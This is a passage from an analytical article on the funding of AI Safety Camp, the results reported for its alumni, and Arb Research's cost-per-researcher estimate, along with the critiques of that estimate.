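The match gave the organisers a better appeal to donors than another warning of closure. By late January 2026, $90,000 of it remained, so donors had already claimed $20,000. Manifund lists only Bushnaq's $5,000 in the preceding months, which suggests that most of the matched money was given outside Manifund.

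In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for at least $20,000 and ideally $90,000, enough to use up the matching funds. The first $126,000, including matched money, would cover salaries and project costs. Further money, up to $180,000, would let the organisers plan further ahead and look for another colleague. With 41 days left, the page had raised nothing. Then a single donor gave $40,000, and a later version of the appeal listed $50,000 in remaining matching funds. Only $290 followed on Manifund. The two donors who commented there didn't mention Mowshowitz, although his verdict was at the top of the page. One of them, Erik Leklem, was working on a camp project at the time and leaving a career in the US government to work on AI safety.

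Unless other people gave directly, nearly $50,000 of the match went unclaimed. In that case, the appeal brought in about $80,000 with matching, well short of $126,000. SFF's unconditional money could fill the gap, but the camp also had the eleventh edition to pay for. In late November 2026, $13,021 of the camp's donations was still in Ellen's Manifund account. The organisers have gone ahead with recruiting teams for the twelfth edition, so they presumably have enough to run it. The public figures don't show whether their salaries are fully covered or whether anything will be left for a thirteenth.

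The managers of LTFF, one of the camp's earlier funders, have since stepped back and closed the fund because they believed its donors had trusted them personally to spend the money as intended. In a notice that the Effective Altruism Forum displays alongside *Funding Case AI Safety Camp 10*, they point to the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund from EA Funds. That fund mainly supports technical AI safety and governance but also covers field-building, so the camp could apply.

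The table lists the known funding, with Manifund totals as of late November 2026.

| When | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | LTFF | $85,000 |
| 2021 | SFP | $35,000 |
| June 2022 | Probably FTX's charitable arm | $290,000 (the camp later froze $255,000 of FTX money) |
| By 2023 | SFF | At least $99,000, for stipends |
| 2023–25 | Manifund donors, tenth edition | $68,463 |
| 2023–24 | Other private donors | $7,500 |
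| 2024 | SFF speculation grants | $30,000 |
| 2025–26 | Manifund donors, eleventh edition | $45,185 |
| 2025 | SFF | $90,000, plus up to $110,000 in matching |
| 2026 | Manifund donors, twelfth edition | $40,290 |
| To date | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | None known |

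## What is known about the alumni

Mowshowitz relied on the camp's reputation and gave no figures for what its participants went on to do. In the appeal for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp reported that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations, and that projects begun at the camp had received $1.4 million in grants. These totals date from around the start of 2025.

### The camp's own count

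The organisers' total of 43 includes only the positions they know about. Alongside it they list 29 jobs and at least 16 founders, as well as some interns, scholars and a contractor. The jobs and founders add up to 45, and the organisers don't explain the difference. One guess is that they may have left out one job at OpenAI and one at DeepMind, which would fit their opinion that jobs at OpenAI do net harm. The first nine editions had about 410 participants, counting returning participants each time, so there is roughly one job for every ten participants. The total includes jobs that alumni might well have got without the camp.

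The 10 organisations are those with at least one alumnus among their founders. The organisers say some grew out of conversations at the camp, including Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab.

The grants total is the easiest figure to check because the organisers itemise it. The listed grants add up to $1.378 million and went to 11 of about 100 teams.

| Project | Edition | Grants | Share |
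|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals for high-risk AI | 8th | $594,000 | 43% |
| Whether AGI is inherently unsafe | 7th | $305,000 | 22% |
| Modelling cooperation | 3rd | $240,000 | 17% |
| Modularity in neural networks | 6th | $125,000 | 9% |
| Seven others | 1st–9th | $114,000 | 8% |

Two projects received 65 per cent of the money. Ellen leads the second, which tries to formalise the argument that nobody can control AGI. SFF, which also funds the camp, gave slightly more than half of the total, so the grants are only partly an independent judgement of the camp's work. But Open Philanthropy, which isn't known to have funded the camp, gave the policy project $200,000. The list probably omits some grants, since Bushnaq once had to tell Ellen about a missing one. For a donor who shares Mowshowitz's worry about scarce funding, these grants also have a downside, because other projects could have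 used the money.

AI Standards Lab, which helps write safety standards for AI, is the clearest success. Ariel Gil, who leads it with Koen Holtman, took part in the eighth edition and said in a comment on AI Safety Camp's appeal that the lab began as a camp project. The policy project is the only one from that edition on the grant list, so the $594,000 very probably went to the lab. Gil guessed that without the camp, finding a full-time job in the field would have taken at least another year and the European Union's forthcoming standards would be much weaker.

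Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is better known, but the camp's role in it is less clear. Two of Apollo's founders and four other staff are alumni of the camp. Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, has said that the camp influenced his decision to go further into AI safety but that MATS influenced him more.

Mowshowitz recommended both organisations in 2024, Apollo with High confidence and AI Standards Lab with Medium, and didn't mention the camp in either entry. He also listed two smaller groups with alumni among their founders, the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group and the Existential Risk Observatory. At least four of the organisations he wanted donors to fund instead of talent funnels therefore have founders who went through the camp, which complicates his case against funnels.

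### Arb's estimate of the camp's effect

In January 2024, Arb Research, a research consultancy, tried to estimate how many successful alumni would have succeeded anyway, which a list of them can't show. Sam Holton, who led the work, surveyed participants from every edition and got replies from 24, about a tenth of them. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, so Holton's team also traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, all of which ran online.

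Of those 101 people, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project itself or anything that followed from it. Holton then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have published without the camp. That left eight people (7.9 per cent of the 101), and Holton judged that the camp had plausibly changed the course of their careers. In the survey, four of the 24 called the camp pivotal, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

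Holton concluded, with 70 per cent confidence, that the camp turns 5 to 10 per cent of participants into AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Holton had expected to find hardly any such people. Because there were only eight, sampling error alone would allow a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent. Arb also had no comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Everyone who applies is already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have joined the field without the camp.

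Publications are a crude measure. A single paper on any AI topic was enough to count, while people who went into policy or campaigning may never publish. The rule against follow-on work also excludes anyone whose camp project became their career, such as Bushnaq. He continued the research he began at the sixth edition for two years, first on LTFF grants and then at Apollo. Arb named him as probably the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal.

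### The cost of a new researcher

Arb Research divided the camp's annual budget by the number of new researchers it would produce. The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Holton assumed 100 participants. The cost per new researcher ranges from $6,000, at the low budget and a 10 per cent conversion rate, to $60,000, at the high budget and a 5 per cent rate. The summary gives only the two middle results, $12,000 and $30,000, and the camp used that range in its fundraising.

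The middle column uses the $189,000 that Ellen reported spending on the tenth edition, which is more realistic than the organisers' budgets because those were proposals. The top row uses Arb's lowest rate, which Arb calculated by assuming that the camp converted none of the roughly 225 people who didn't answer the survey.

| Conversion rate | $60,000 budget | $189,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
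| 1.6% (4 of 249 participants) | $37,000 | $118,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% (Arb's low estimate) | $12,000 | $38,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% (8 of 101 tracked) | $7,600 | $24,000 | $38,000 |
| 10% (Arb's high estimate) | $6,000 | $19,000 | $30,000 |

The 1.6 per cent rate is surely too low, since some people who didn't reply must have benefited. At Arb's rates, the tenth edition would have cost $19,000 to $38,000 per new researcher, somewhat more than the headline range.

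That headline range pairs the cheap camp with the low conversion rate and the expensive camp with the high one. This would make sense if spending five times as much doubled the rate, but Arb gives no evidence that it does. Most of the extra money would go on stipends, which Linsefors thinks add little. If the conversion rate is the same at both budgets, the expensive camp costs five times as much per researcher. Later in the report, Holton uses about $40,000 per new researcher without explaining why this is above the headline range.

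Arb calculated that LTFF paid $53,000 a year to people learning to do AI safety research and $80,000 a year to working researchers. At the tenth edition's actual cost and any of Arb's rates, the camp looks cheaper per new researcher than the training grants, even if every grant produces one. At a rate of 1.6 per cent, the camp looks more than twice as expensive.

The most serious weakness is that Arb took the conversion rate from editions held before the research-lead format and applied it to the current camp. The current rate could be higher or lower, and the 101 careers Arb traced don't show which.

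### Objections to the estimate

The camp paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni, and they and the camp's organisers commented on the draft. Leech was also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and Holton and Yagudin present him as a typical researcher from the camp. Holton had no connection to the camp. Linsefors pointed out that Arb could expect no further payments whatever it found, and said she wanted to hear about anything bad. A commenter replied that people still feel indebted to whoever pays them. Ellen largely agreed and advised readers to treat the report with some skepticism and look for unsound premises.

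Anyone can redo the arithmetic, so the conflict of interest matters most where Holton had to use judgement, mainly in reducing 21 people to eight. Arb names only two of the eight, Fabien Roger of Redwood Research and Alex Mallen of EleutherAI, so outsiders can't check the rest.

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group, objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants for Arb to evaluate them as a single programme. Holton answered that the main estimate used only three online editions for this reason. Leech added that the report could have emphasised more that the result probably doesn't generalise. They addressed the difference between online and in-person camps but conceded Kulveit's point about every other edition, including all those a donor could now fund.

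The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa doubted that counting researchers was the right approach. A few people produce most of the valuable research, so Kwa wanted to know the total value of what alumni had produced. Kwa also noticed that only two of the papers the camp listed were from after 2021, one in a second-tier journal and the other in a conference workshop. Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers, too few to show a decline. Linsefors said that the list covered only papers written directly from camp projects, while most of the benefit comes from what participants learn and do later.

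Bushnaq and Linsefors answer the point about papers well, but Kwa's main argument still holds. If a few alumni account for most of the value, the average cost per researcher is not very informative, and the estimate depends on whether the camp was decisive for those few. Linsefors accepted this and had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni.

Holton roughly estimated the value of each new researcher after a commenter suggested a model from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The model measures training programmes by the quality-adjusted years of research they produce. Holton assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of work, which gives 333 years of research per $1 million, or $3,000 for each year. This was similar to the model's result for a training course called ML Safety Scholars.

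Joel Becker found this much too optimistic. The model discounts future work by 20 per cent a year, because research may matter less the later it comes, and at that rate even an endless career is worth only five years of work today. It also counts a research engineer as a tenth of a research scientist. Holton accepted both points and recalculated, counting ten years of work as 4.5, assuming that only half of the new researchers would become scientists, and ignoring the engineers. The result fell to about 75 years of research per $1 million. A three-year delay while new researchers get started would halve that again, raising the cost to roughly $27,000 per year of research. That is nine times the first estimate, and it excludes the researcher's salary.

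### Speeding people up, and sharing the credit

Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, thought Arb had left out an important benefit. MATS believes much of its value comes from helping people become competent sooner, including people who would have entered the field anyway. Holton and Yagudin gave the camp no credit for this. With a 20 per cent discount rate and a ten-year career, starting one year earlier is worth about a fifth of a conversion. If a third of participants gained a year, which is one way to read the eight "nudged" replies, the total benefit would be about as large as the benefit from conversions. The survey is too small and too skewed to show that a third did.

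Several alumni say the camp helped them start working in AI safety sooner. JJ Hepburn, who took part in the third edition and later joined Linsefors at AI Safety Support, estimated that the camp led to full-time work in the field at least 18 months earlier. Bushnaq thought that without the camp he would probably have taken at least a year longer to find a job in AI safety, and might never have found one.

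Kidd's other main point is that many people go through several programmes, which reduces the camp's share of the credit and makes it hard to say which programme made the difference. One alumnus, who posts as jacquesthibs, left a job and spent four months learning and working on a camp project. The project's mentors spent much of their time in the EleutherAI research community, so jacquesthibs joined it, then took an introductory course, attended MATS twice and got a grant for independent research. If each programme claimed jacquesthibs as a success, donors would count the same career several times.

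Kidd suggested judging each programme by how well it does its part in a sequence that takes people from awareness to employment. Linsefors rejected this model because participants arrive at very different stages and don't move through them in order. One research lead from the previous year, for example, had come back to join someone else's project. Linsefors preferred to ask alumni how much each programme had mattered to them, and said Arb would publish the answers in a second report, along with its interviews of the most successful alumni.

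Kidd also thought that good research leads were the scarcest people in the field, and reported that several MATS alumni credited the camp with helping them become good leads. Arb had assumed that established researchers gain nothing from the camp. That assumption matters more for the current format, because about one participant in five is a lead. Leong, for example, reported that leading a project had changed the direction of his research.

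### What alumni say

Most of the detailed testimony appears on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page, where people who disliked the camp had little reason to post. Some of it is still specific enough to be informative. Marcel Mir joined the ninth edition soon after a law degree and worked on a tool to help AI developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. The team submitted its proposal to the EU's AI Office, and Mir was about to move to Brussels to work for the Center for Democracy and Technology. Tristan Williams, who led a project in the same edition, said that two of its members had since switched to AI safety. At least one told Williams that the project was a significant part of the reason, though Williams did not know what they would have done otherwise.

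Arb's survey is less selective, but small. Of 20 respondents, 14 had put their camp work on later applications, and two of those thought it had been crucial to getting grants or jobs. About 30 per cent said the camp had greatly helped their career. Very few reported bad experiences, mostly frustration with how a project or team had gone. Linsefors has also mentioned a participant who regretted joining and would have learned more doing something else with the time.

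Arb Research and the organisers don't always agree on what counts as a good outcome. Arb assumed that more AI safety research is good and that the camp does no harm. It listed Rai Pokorny, who left Google for OpenAI's Superalignment team, among the alumni with successful careers in AI safety, though it thought the camp had probably played a smaller part in his case. The organisers would count that job as a net harm. One such career hardly changes the totals, but a donor who shares the organisers' view would not count every job in AI safety as a benefit.

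### The editions since Arb's assessment

The organisers have published far more about recent projects than about the people who worked on them. After the ninth edition, AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* linked to project summaries and recordings. By the 2025 count, less than a year after that edition ended, two of its projects had received $10,000 each.

For the tenth edition, AI Safety Camp reported that projects had led to papers, grants and moves into full-time AI safety work, but didn't say how many. The results in the project summaries vary widely. One team found that simple probes could detect deception in language models about as well as a second model acting as judge, and received computing time for further work. Two newcomers became co-authors of a paper by the researcher Abram Demski. Another team got stuck while training an interpretability tool and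 reported inconclusive results from a related experiment. Two campaigners for Stop AI handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week and spoke to thousands of people. The projects give people practice, but the summaries don't cover anyone's career after the camp.

The eleventh edition ended in April 2026. In its appeal for the twelfth, AI Safety Camp wrote that participants were still producing research, getting jobs and starting organisations, and linked to lists of project outputs. It did not update the figures of 43 jobs, 10 organisations and $1.4 million, and it quoted no findings from Arb's second report in this appeal or the previous one.

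Holton had already suggested repeating the analysis for the eighth edition, the first in the current format. That edition produced AI Standards Lab, so the format has had at least one substantial success. It ended more than three years ago, a longer interval than Arb allowed for the sixth edition, so the same method could now show how often participants in the current format go on to work in the field.
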